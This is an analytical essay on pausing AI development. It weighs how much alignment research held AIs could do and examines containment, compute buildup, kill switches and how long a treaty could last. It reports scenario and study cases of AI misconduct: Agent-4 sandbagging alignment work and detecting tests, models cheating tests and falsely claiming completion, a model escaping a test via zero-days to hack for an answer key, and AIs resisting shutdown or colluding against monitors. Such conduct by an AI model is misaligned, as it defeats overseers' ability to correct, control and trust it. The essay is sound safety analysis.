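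An alarm also limits how much AI help a company can use during a pause. In Plan C, the AIs keep working on alignment throughout the pause. OpenAI's September pause covered the use of tools, which AIs need for most research, so it removed much of the help that was supposed to make the time valuable. A company that distrusts its best model has to rely on people and weaker systems, as OpenBrain does after its vote.

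Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, asks for an extra year or two, much longer than any of these pauses. The trigger he gives is not a single accident but that AI has started to improve itself across the industry. He proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. With a lead of about six months over China and probably less over its American rivals, no company could take a year or two alone, so the delay depends on coordination within the industry and between countries.

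## What research the held systems could do

The amount of alignment research done during a delay of a year or two, as Amodei proposes, would depend heavily on which AIs were available to do it. Anyone who picks a capability level for a slowdown has to make an assumption about how useful AIs at that level would be, and the scenarios differ widely on this.

| Where the slowdown comes | Who does the alignment research | Time allowed | What the research has to achieve |
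|---|---|---|---|
| Near today's level | People, with today's AIs as assistants | Years to decades | Methods that experts agree would work on superintelligence |
| After a superhuman AI researcher, with a step back | Safer-1 and hundreds of people | About three months | An aligned AI about as capable as Agent-4 |
| When a short lead runs out (Plan C) | AIs that could run AI development themselves | A few months | AIs trustworthy enough to take over development |
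| At top-expert level (Plan A) | Enormous numbers of expert-level AIs | About five years, or longer if needed | Methods sure to work on superintelligence |

The times are hard to compare because the goals differ. By January 2028, OpenBrain needs only an AI at roughly Agent-4's level that it can trust, and from then on it relies on each system to check the next. Under Plan A, nobody builds superintelligence until people have a method they expect to work on it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* therefore needs less research than Plan A but takes more risk at each step.

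### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo helped write both the three-month repair in *AI 2027* and the ten-year schedule of Plan A. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in late July 2026, he says that "probably a few months are not enough" to solve alignment. He calls three months obviously too short and thinks the work will probably take more than a year. Asked whether people would succeed with enough time, he answers "Yes, probably", but only if they carry out Plan A really well. Overall, he thinks they will not solve these problems in time.

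He argues that hardly anything difficult has ever taken only three months. This is weak evidence about AIs, because an AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person would do 25 years of thinking in that time. He also expects that developers will have to stop and restart training several times, which is a stronger argument because faster thinking does little to shorten a training run.

Kokotajlo's figures also suggest that he expects extra researchers to stop helping fairly soon. He imagines a billion honest AIs at a hundred times human speed, which would do as much thinking as 100 billion people. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, running at about 50 times human speed, equal to some 15 million people. Kokotajlo's workforce is more than 6,000 times larger, and he still gives it "a few years". This is partly because its goal is harder, and presumably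 also because adding researchers cannot speed up some steps. *AI 2027* describes a similar limit in capabilities research, where the Agent-4 copies speed up progress only about fiftyfold because they have too little computing power for their experiments.

### Are AIs good at the part that matters?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubts that more capable AIs would help enough to justify the added danger. In the commenter's experience, alignment research isn't limited by the things current AIs do well or are on track to do well, especially when it comes to the exceptional work that brings a solution much closer. An assistant that writes all the code saves little time for an alignment researcher who spends most of the day looking for the right question.

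The objection is difficult to apply to AI at top-expert level. By definition, such an AI matches the best people at almost all cognitive tasks, so it should do alignment research about as well as the best alignment researchers. The commenter could reply that this research falls outside "almost all" because it is rare, hard to teach and hard to grade. Regulators might also declare that AIs had reached the level because they passed tests in law, medicine and engineering, even if they were still poor at the research the hold was for. Plan A depends on AIs gaining research ability along with the other abilities, and nothing about the way companies train AI guarantees that.

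AIs as good as the best alignment researchers might still not solve alignment, since those researchers have not solved it. Plan A relies on the AIs' number and speed to make up for this. Supporters of a long halt tend to think the field needs better ideas instead, and would rather wait for those.

### Three months at 20 times the speed

Safer-1 has a progress multiplier of 20. If alignment research sped up as much as algorithmic progress does, three months with Safer-1 would equal five years of work by people alone.

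A multiplier of 20 allows at most five years of research in three months, and the events in the story suggest less. OpenBrain spends October building Safer-1, and hundreds of alignment researchers join only in the month before Safer-2 is ready. At 20 times the normal speed, that month produces 20 months of research. Yet *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of top researchers would have needed many years to do the same work without AI. If "many" means ten, alignment research has to go 40 times faster for three months, or 120 times faster for one.

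The multiplier does not cover alignment research, and *AI 2027* gives no separate figure for it. The multiplier for alignment research could be higher than 20, because some of that work is mostly thinking and needs few chips, so a chip shortage would slow it less.

Three months of work could also yield much less progress, since people have to check the results. People still read Safer-1's experiment reports, and earlier in the story they need several days to double-check a day of Agent-3's work. Suppose that checking takes a tenth of the effort in an all-human project and that AIs cannot do any of it. Then even infinitely fast AIs could speed the project up only tenfold, and three months would yield at most two and a half years of progress. If the AIs did the other nine-tenths at 20 times human speed, the project would go about seven times faster, and three months would yield less than two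 years of progress.

OpenBrain could do less checking, and would probably feel pressure to do so with DeepCent close behind. The research would then appear faster, but Safer-2 would be more likely to have an undetected fault. A hold of several years under a treaty relieves some of this pressure. At the same seven-fold speed, Plan A's five-year hold would equal 35 years of human research, before counting the much larger number of AIs.

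### Work that only looks good

These calculations assume that the AIs are trying to do good alignment research. In *AI 2027*, the strongest ones are not.

Agent-3's training has taught it to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is not always what is good. Early on, it uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting, and sometimes invents data. After honesty training, it passes tests on well-defined machine learning tasks, where researchers can recognise a false answer, but it still tells people what they want to hear on more philosophical questions, including many in alignment research.

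Agent-4 deliberately underperforms only on the small share of alignment research that it thinks might solve the alignment problem or expose Agent-4. It does the rest properly, so a manager who counted finished experiments would think it was a superb research team. One clue to the underperformance is that when Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do the work badly.

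In October 2027, Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress 70-fold and Safer-1 only 20-fold, but Safer-1 is the more valuable alignment researcher because people can see what it is thinking. A more capable AI usually does more valuable research if its aims stay the same. If its aims get worse as it becomes more capable, its work on the hardest questions can become worthless, or harmful if people act on false results. A project that stops at its most capable system might therefore gain less from the delay than a project that goes back to a less capable one.

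Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that something similar could happen even if no AI were sabotaging the research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe, much as the Safer models do. Each round produces an overall estimate of the probability that the next AI is not secretly pursuing its own aims.

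Making that estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One is judging how well test results predict real behaviour, since developers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe to see what it does and must run safer tests instead.

Another is combining evidence. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous AI 10% of the time. All three would miss it once in 1,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they rest on the same false assumption. The 10% figure could therefore be right for each test while the overall estimate was wrong by a factor of 100. Bowkis and colleagues expect more shared mistakes in AI research than in human research, because the AIs doing it may share weights, training data and training methods.

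They also expect the mistakes to be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. In one of their examples, an AI names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Some current models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples.

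This also counts against human-only research, though less strongly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity. Physics corrects such errors because experiments can refute them. Alignment researchers have no safe way to run such experiments on superintelligence, so a longer halt would not by itself reveal their mistakes.

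Bowkis and colleagues don't discuss particular scenarios, but their argument implies that a hold at any level would have a limited benefit. Over several years, people would use the held AIs in millions of situations, and accidents or odd behaviour would reveal some mistaken beliefs about those AIs. Mistakes about how a method would work on a much more capable AI would stay hidden until somebody built that AI. The extra time in Plan A is therefore more useful for checking whether top-expert AIs are trustworthy than whether their plan for superintelligence is right.

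### Two studies of the same model

In the summer of 2026, two research groups gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, very different kinds of AI research to do.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Opus 4.8 fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception, caving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, making claims that a source does not support, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three work with Anthropic. For each fault, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model on a single chip for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. It could read the other copies' results before trying again.

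The score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved on all of them. The AIs never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also held out another benchmark for each fault.

On all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the benchmark the AIs had not worked on. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and, for almost all the faults, to longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The faults did not disappear. In comparisons on caving in to users, for example, the full set-up closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one.

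For comparison with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had written on at least one of the faults and averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults the researchers chose, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

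They also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the AIs chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. This is some evidence against the commenter who thinks that AIs lack what alignment research needs, but only for problems that already have a good test. On those problems the AIs mostly adapted known methods. For example, when the fault was caving in to users, 98% of their proposals were variations on one published approach.

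In a further experiment, a weaker model trained a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, writing training examples to correct all ten faults at once. The training needed only about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on a simulated-conversation test of alignment, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This resembles one step in the chain OpenBrain uses to build successor models. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *AI 2027*, intensive training on other tasks gradually wears away the models' good behaviour.

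Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set Opus 4.8 a task with no score to improve. They took the main question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers' findings were not yet online, so the AI could not look up the answers. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and free access to the web to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work.

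The AI did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas were close to the human authors' ideas, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within about ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the design, often for the same reasons the human graders later gave, it added caveats and carried on. It finished both projects with time left and more than half of its model budget unspent.

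Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failures are less likely to have come from one company's model or the software around it. But the sample was only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models are already available, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

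Both groups used the same model, so the contrast comes mainly from the tasks. Opus 4.8 could keep searching for a better score, but it could not recognize when an open question had a good answer or when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues' result therefore supports the critics' view of what current AIs lack. It is weak evidence about AIs at top-expert level, which would by definition be good at open questions.

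Chen and colleagues' result gives some support to the method in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's work with Safer-1 is also a search for a better score, measured by reading the AI's written thoughts, and AIs can probably do that kind of search very fast. But when the AIs in the study worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. OpenBrain could have the same problem if reading an AI's thoughts were its only reliable measure.

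These studies make a halt near today's level look somewhat better than its critics suggest. Companies could use existing models to work on every fault that people know how to measure, at about $4 an hour per copy, compared with the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. People would still have to find the faults nobody has measured and supply most of the new ideas, as supporters of a halt already expect.

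### Results that would separate the positions

Repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test on alignment questions with each new generation of models would show whether research judgement improves along with other capabilities. If the grades for the models' papers rose steadily as the models became more capable, Plan A's assumption about AIs at top-expert level would be much easier to believe. The commenter who doubts Plan A would have a strong case for stopping earlier if the papers still earned clear rejections while models kept improving at coding and benchmarks.

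Good grades would not show that the work can be trusted, since the graders might miss the same errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. One way to find out would be to train models with hidden faults known to only one team, then ask AIs of different abilities how likely each model was to be safe. If stronger AIs were right more often, their research would be more useful at higher capability levels. If they only became better at persuading human reviewers, the extra capability would make the delay less useful. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so a good result would be less informative than a bad one.

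The speed of alignment research needs a separate measurement. Researchers could give similar teams the same alignment problem, some with AI and some without, and compare how long they took to reach a reproducible result. A threefold speed-up would make OpenBrain's three months equal to nine months of human work, far short of the many years that *AI 2027* says people would need. The trial would have to include problems that take people months, so by the time it finished the companies would probably be using better models than the ones tested.

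## What can go wrong during a hold

A government that holds AI at some level to use it for research also faces the risks of that AI until the hold ends. The hold lasts about three months with systems like Safer-1 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and about five years with AIs as good as top human experts under Plan A. These AIs might deceive people, escape or help criminals. Chips and unused research also pile up during the hold, so if it broke down, the race that followed would be faster than the one before it.

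### Three misaligned systems

Agent-3, Agent-4 and Safer-1 are all misaligned in *AI 2027*, but continuing to use each one would carry very different risks. If a company stayed at Agent-3's level, the main risks would be bad research and false reassurance. Agent-4 is plotting and runs the company's security, so every extra day of use would give it another opportunity to act. If Safer-1 were plotting, people would probably notice, because they can read its reasoning.

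How safe a hold is depends only partly on capability. Safer-2 is about as capable as Agent-4, but OpenBrain can tolerate it because it is aligned and its reasoning is readable. A hold at the level of a superhuman AI researcher could therefore be fairly safe or disastrous, depending on which of the two the company was running, and a treaty that limited only capability would allow either.

Rolling back to an earlier system carries its own danger, because the company has to shut down an AI that may resist. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a version of the story in which Agent-4 does not "go down without a fight", which the team thinks is plausible at its level of capability and misalignment. In that version, OpenBrain also has two strong competitors only a month behind. Most of the risk in a rollback comes at the beginning, when the company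 moves against the dangerous system, whereas in Plan A the risk is spread over years.

Model theft is easier to prevent during a hold than during a race. Early in *AI 2027*, about 5% of OpenBrain's staff work on security, but the company mostly stops them from introducing measures that would slow research. A company that had already agreed to slow down would have less reason to block those measures. It would also have more to protect if it held at a higher capability level. Stealing Agent-1 in early 2026 could speed up the thief's research by nearly 50%, while Agent-3 speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold by August 2027.

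### Containing expert-level AIs for years

Plan A hopes that AIs at top-expert level will be mostly well behaved but does not count on it. Alexander describes the precautions in Astral Codex Ten. The AIs run in data centres where guards search everyone who enters or leaves, and the network connections are so slow that copying an AI's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch what each AI does and report anything suspicious to people. Security teams, helped by AIs playing the part of a misaligned system, keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses.

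Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned AIs under tight guard, to learn how well they could hack or manipulate people and to check that these abilities were not enough for them to escape. If an AI escaped anyway, or nearly did, people would be ready to bargain with it instead of treating it only as an enemy. Kokotajlo stresses in the 80,000 Hours interview that the monitors should be AIs that developers trained independently of one another, since copies of an AI might share its faults and its reasons for hiding them.

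One critic of Plan A doubts that even the best version of these precautions would be enough, or that dozens of companies would use it every time for years. The critic says Anthropic and OpenAI have trained models on their own written reasoning, and expects some company to make a similar mistake. Such training can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of the text people read. A company can do this by accident, and its monitors would then see fewer warnings, which would look like an improvement.

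The risk of a serious lapse grows with the number of companies and years. Suppose 24 companies each had a 0.1% chance of one per year. Over five years, the chance of at least one lapse would be about 11%. If each company's yearly chance were 1%, it would be about 70%. A lapse would not usually let an AI escape, because other layers of defence would remain, but the same people run several of those layers. Another critic points out that in the hypothetical disasters in the plan's appendix on failures, the monitoring works and officials explain its findings away. For example, regulators defer to the companies or approve a system because they want the project to succeed.

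A commenter under Mowshowitz's review thinks the whole idea is hopeless because nobody could keep millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann within any political order, and superintelligence would follow within a few years. One of the plan's modellers replies by asking who would build superintelligence, since legal research would be open to inspection, and a hidden project would be short of chips and would struggle to use the legal AIs for research without the monitors noticing. This is a reasonable answer about superintelligence, but it does not settle whether people would stay in charge of an economy in which such AIs did nearly all the work.

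Another commenter there thinks using monitors from many different companies would help, because a hostile AI would be unlikely to find a single trick that worked on all of them. But if every model in a data centre were hostile, they could work together. The plan therefore needs at least some AIs to be trustworthy early in the hold, when researchers are still learning how to make them trustworthy.

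People might also misuse AIs that are working as intended. Kokotajlo ranks misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states last among his five main worries, since defenders will usually have more and better AIs. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because one group with a good pathogen might do harm that no defence could stop in time. This risk lasts as long as people have access to the AIs, and it grows as the AIs get better at biology. Alexander notes that people could also misuse the AIs' inventions, for example by using the technology behind a cancer cure to make something very dangerous. This is one reason the plan confines AI-run industry to monitored zones.

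Holding AIs at one capability level for people's benefit may also wrong the AIs. One critic complains that *AI 2040* calculates the economic effects of the pause at length but never weighs its moral harm in the main text. The plan does give AIs welfare teams, payment, and a right to refuse distressing tasks, and it stores retired AIs instead of deleting them. The critic thinks these protections serve mainly to win the AIs' cooperation with rules that people wrote without them, but does not conclude that the pause is wrong. Nobody knows whether such AIs would have interests that people could violate. If they did, the harm would grow with their number, which doubles once or twice a year under Plan A.

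### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AIs broke out of a test environment. They were less capable than the AIs in every proposed hold except the earliest. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours later that month that an OpenAI model had escaped by using zero-days, which are security flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about, and had then hacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answer key.

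On that account, the model was trying to get a good result on a task OpenAI had given it, not to gain power or freedom. Kokotajlo thought researchers had already seen each part of this behaviour separately, but not all of it together in one real event. He expects AIs with longer-term goals to fail much more ambitiously.

This is good evidence that an AI does not need top-expert ability to get out of a badly guarded test. It is weaker evidence about Plan A's guarded data centres, where slow connections and outside monitors would add barriers. But far more AIs would run during a hold than in a test, and for much longer, giving them many more chances to find a weak point.

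Outsiders also learned little at first. Kokotajlo complained to Lawfare in early August that OpenAI was releasing only a few details, and METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their independent reports. Under Plan A's research transparency, outside researchers could have studied the whole episode almost immediately.

A halt near today's level would keep systems like these in use, so it would also need better security. It would at least give companies time to fix each fault before a more capable system arrived. This works well for failures people can see, but a cleverer AI might hide its misalignment, and years without an incident would then be poor evidence of safety.

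### Dry tinder

Even if the AIs behaved perfectly, a hold under Plan A would make a later race more dangerous. Tom Davidson warns in an essay for Forethought that computing power and unused algorithms would build up during the hold. If the deal then collapsed, a project that set its AIs to improving themselves would have far more of both than it would have had in 2030.

On the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, reaching roughly 100 times its 2030 level. It grows fivefold again the next year and then about 60% a year until 2040, when it reaches roughly 10,000 times its 2030 level. Davidson reports the team's estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An intelligence explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster (5 × 5) with the 2033 stock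 than with the 2030 stock, and about 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) with the 2040 stock.

In August, Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster for each tenfold increase and ten times faster for a hundredfold increase. The table applies both estimates to an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| If the deal breaks in | Computing power, 2030 = 1 | Duration at 5× per tenfold increase | Duration at about 3× per tenfold increase |
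|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 | About two weeks | About five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 14 hours | Under four days |

The 2040 figures come from extending a rule of thumb a long way. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra chips do not shorten that wait, so the explosion might take several times longer than the table shows. But even a month would leave governments very little time to react, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the explosion might take only a few months without any build-up.

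The table leaves out algorithms, which add to the danger. A project that broke the deal could immediately start using every published method that the Consortium had banned. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement writes that a breakthrough in algorithms would have a much bigger effect in a world with so many chips than in one that had limited them. As chips and published methods spread, more companies and countries would be able to set off a fast explosion, and a single defector could be enough to start one.

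The amount of computing power that builds up during a hold depends more on the hold's length and rules than on its capability level. At Plan A's early growth rate, a three-month slowdown like OpenBrain's would add about 50% to the stock of computing power, which would speed up an intelligence explosion by only a third. A three-year halt near today's capability level would build up as much computing power as Plan A does by 2033, unless it also restrained the chip industry. This supports the commenter who would dismantle the chip factories.

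### Destroying the data centres

The AI Futures Project proposes making new computing power easy to destroy. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where each could quickly seize or bomb the other's. The chips would also have kill switches. As Davidson describes them, each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the other country. If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy the new data centres, leaving both with roughly the chips they had at the start. The team calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

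Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier proposed a related form of deterrence, in which rivals sabotage the AI project of any state that tries to gain dominance through AI, much as nuclear powers deter one another with the threat of retaliation. Plan A differs in that the countries would agree in advance to make their data centres vulnerable.

Kokotajlo calls making data centres easy to destroy a fail-safe, and told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. He imagines a conflict over Taiwan in which the United States and China stop letting each other inspect their data centres. Each would then fear that the other was racing to superintelligence, and might fire missiles at the other's data centres even if they had not been made easy to destroy. If they had been, the two countries might be able to destroy them without starting a world war.

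Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation in time, destroy the data centres quickly enough, or be willing to destroy them at all. He warns that detection within several days could be too late, because the intelligence explosion might already be over. By his numbers, an explosion would last about two weeks in 2033 and much less than a week in 2040. A project that broke the deal could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so he suggests that AIs everywhere should refuse such work. That would also hinder the people strengthening the monitoring, who need to look for its weaknesses too.

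Responding quickly would be difficult even after a violation was detected. The country breaking the deal could disable the kill switches beforehand, send troops to defend its data centres, or copy its best AIs and methods elsewhere, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres and from the country that hosts them.

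A third power would make a hold harder to maintain. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres within America's reach and some within China's, America could not stop a European project without China's help. America would then depend on its main rival for its security, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threatened punishment. If America breaks the deal, China can either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence could here stop China from carrying out the punishment that is supposed to make America keep its word. China would choose destruction only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would probably end in AI takeover, and new leaders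 might not be.

Davidson also concludes that governments would have to destroy most of the physical economy, not just some data centres. A country that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild its computing power, and a country that kept its billions of robots could soon rebuild the factories. Under Plan A, most people would have no job by then, and Alexander says governments would tie the citizen's dividend to computing power. A president who ordered the destruction would therefore cut off most voters' income to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against much milder limits on selling its chips.

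Kokotajlo partly answers this in his comments. He expects that in a conflict each country would seize the data centres on its side, and that the owners would wreck them first to prevent this, so nobody would need to decide to sacrifice the whole economy at once. But an invasion takes time, and the owner might have copied everything important by then. Kokotajlo also describes the mechanism as a last resort, for use only when relations are already very bad, but a country that secretly breaks the deal would try to keep relations calm until it had won.

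*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining this stalemate in detail but giving no procedures for making decisions. The threat is badly suited to small breaches, such as a company training a model slightly above the ceiling. No government would destroy most of its economy over that, so a country could get far past the limits by breaking the rules a little at a time.

Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AIs destroy data centres when they detect a violation, without asking anyone. This would solve the problems of delay and political will. But the hold exists because people do not yet trust AIs, and this fix would require trusting them with enormous destructive power. In *AI 2040*, control of the nuclear weapons passes to AIs only at the end. An automatic system could also act on a false alarm.

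Plan A also helps China catch up, which could help it win a race if the deal broke, because companies publish their algorithms and China's share of computing power grows. By 2040, America would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, they would fall back on chips in storage, of which America would have 80% and China 8%. China would therefore fall much further behind if it carried out its threat to destroy the data centres, which is another reason it might not. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory would probably lead to a single global dictator, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk.

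### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson proposes instead to ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. A breakdown of the deal would then be less dangerous, since whoever broke it would not have a huge stock of new chips to use. Governments could also pause more easily along the way.

He admits that this route probably makes AIs harder to keep safe. With plenty of computing power, companies can build very large models that reason in readable words. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to build smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read. Researchers will eventually need to align such systems or ban the methods forever. Under Plan A, they would leave this to highly capable AIs that they already trusted, whereas on the software route they would have to start with weaker AIs.

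Software also leaks to hidden projects. Inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, about 1/65 of the legal stock, and that fraction would stay the same under a freeze. If the legal stock instead grew 10,000-fold and the hidden project got no new chips, the project would have about 1/650,000 of the legal stock. Davidson would reduce the leak with better security and by favouring methods that need a great many chips, or that run badly on any chips except those in approved data centres. It is unclear how well this would work, since nobody has designed frontier software for that purpose.

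His main argument for starting with software is that governments could change their minds later. If they found they could not trust neuralese models, they could build more data centres, though this would take a while. If they started with hardware and then found they could not reliably detect violations or destroy data centres, they would have to scrap very valuable property. Countries reluctant to destroy their data centres in an emergency would presumably be just as reluctant to do it as a precaution.

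Davidson leans towards starting with software but is unsure which route is safer, and he suspects that the AI Futures Project is unsure too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposes something similar, with heavy limits on chips and slower progress in algorithms, and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Another comment lists the idea among about five plans that can compete with Plan A.

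### How bad the alternative is

Whether it is worth building up computing power during a hold depends on what would happen without a deal. Davidson gives two extreme cases. In the first, an ordinary intelligence explosion would be 99% likely to kill everyone, so making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. In the second, a shortage of computing power would have prevented any fast explosion and kept the risk of extinction at 10%. Plan A would remove that shortage, so a broken deal could cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

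As a rough calculation, suppose a hold that lasts leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe and a race after a broken deal carries a 90% risk. If the default risk is 75%, Plan A is the better choice as long as the chance of such a race is below about 82%. If the default risk is 10%, that threshold falls to about 6%. The AI Futures Project's estimate of roughly 50% for the deal collapsing or badly weakening by 2040 lies between these thresholds, although a weakened deal need not lead to a race. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people would most likely lose control of AI if companies kept racing, and acknowledged that others put the chance at only 10%. With these numbers, someone who agreed with him could accept Plan A even if the data centres might never be destroyed, while someone who put the default risk at 10% would need to be almost certain that the deal would last or that the threat would work.

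## How long a hold can last and whether it stops where intended

Those thresholds assume that governments stop AI at the level they chose and keep it there. Someone has to notice when AI reaches that level and act before it advances further. The agreement then has to last, without anyone using hidden chips or a better algorithm to get around it.

### Stopping in time

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the superhuman AI researcher arrives five months after the superhuman coder, the superintelligent AI researcher three months later, and superintelligence one month after that. The table shows how capable AI would be by the time a government decided whether to halt, if it began considering a halt on the day of each milestone and took two months to decide.

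| Deliberation starts at | Date | Time to the next milestone | Where AI stands two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Five months | Two-fifths of the way to a superhuman AI researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Three months | Two-thirds of the way to a superintelligent AI researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | One month | Superintelligence, which arrived a month earlier |

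The fractions assume steady progress between milestones. The time between milestones shrinks because research speeds up, not because the steps get smaller. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long each step would take people working without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. In March and April, when OpenBrain's multiplier is 4, two months of deliberation allow eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In August and September, when the multiplier is 25 and then 50, they allow 75 months, or more than six years.

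AI 2027 treats these dates as very uncertain. It also predicts longer gaps if the superhuman coder arrives later than March 2027, since slow progress towards that milestone would suggest that the later steps are hard too. But even if every gap were three times as long, the last one would be only three months.

OpenBrain's committee votes in October, about two months after the appendices' date for the superhuman AI researcher, and it votes then only because somebody leaked a memo. Two months is not especially slow for such a decision. METR's researchers needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic, and their estimate still depended heavily on the method. A similar team that started work on the day the superhuman AI researcher arrived would have reported about two weeks before the next milestone.

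A company that overshoots can go back to a weaker system, as OpenBrain does. Two governments would find this harder to do together, because each would have to believe that the other had deleted the stronger system, and a copy of a model's weights is much easier to hide than a data centre.

### Who would notice

In *AI 2027*, the committee responds to signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, so nobody has to measure a capability level. People outside the project would have trouble measuring one. In January 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers, 50 officials and the Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. OpenBrain has promised to show new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only release to outsiders as deployment. The British government therefore learns nothing about the systems OpenBrain uses for its own research.

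Tests may also understate what a system can do. Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its own replacement. It also underperforms on some unrelated tasks, because it guesses that its overseers will use them as a baseline for detecting underperformance. The tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it can tell when it is being tested. A regulator who relied on such tests to enforce a ceiling might approve a system that was already above it.

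Governments also cannot pick a date in advance. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before full automation. Within a year, after METR's report, the team again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A treaty that set its halt date from the December forecast would have set it years too late.

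Plan A deals with these problems mainly by going slowly. A five-year climb leaves room for an 11-week assessment, about 4% of the total, and research transparency would let outsiders see what companies were training. The last stretch is the most dangerous because, on the default trajectory, top-expert-dominating AI comes only two months before superintelligence. If the treaty slowed that stretch by the same factor as the rest, roughly five, governments would have ten months to notice that they had gone too far. But companies would have to follow the rules throughout, and one that broke them might reach superintelligence in two months.

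A halt near today's level avoids most of this, apart from the problem of unreleased models.

### How long a deal might last

Lifland estimates a 35–40% chance that a deal collapses or seriously weakens within five years, and he thinks the two outcomes contribute about equally. He attaches wide error bars to the figure. Assuming the same risk every year makes the estimate easier to compare with holds of other lengths.

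| Risk over five years | Per year | Over three years | Over ten years | Over thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8% | 23% | 58% | 92% |
| 40% | 10% | 26% | 64% | 95% |

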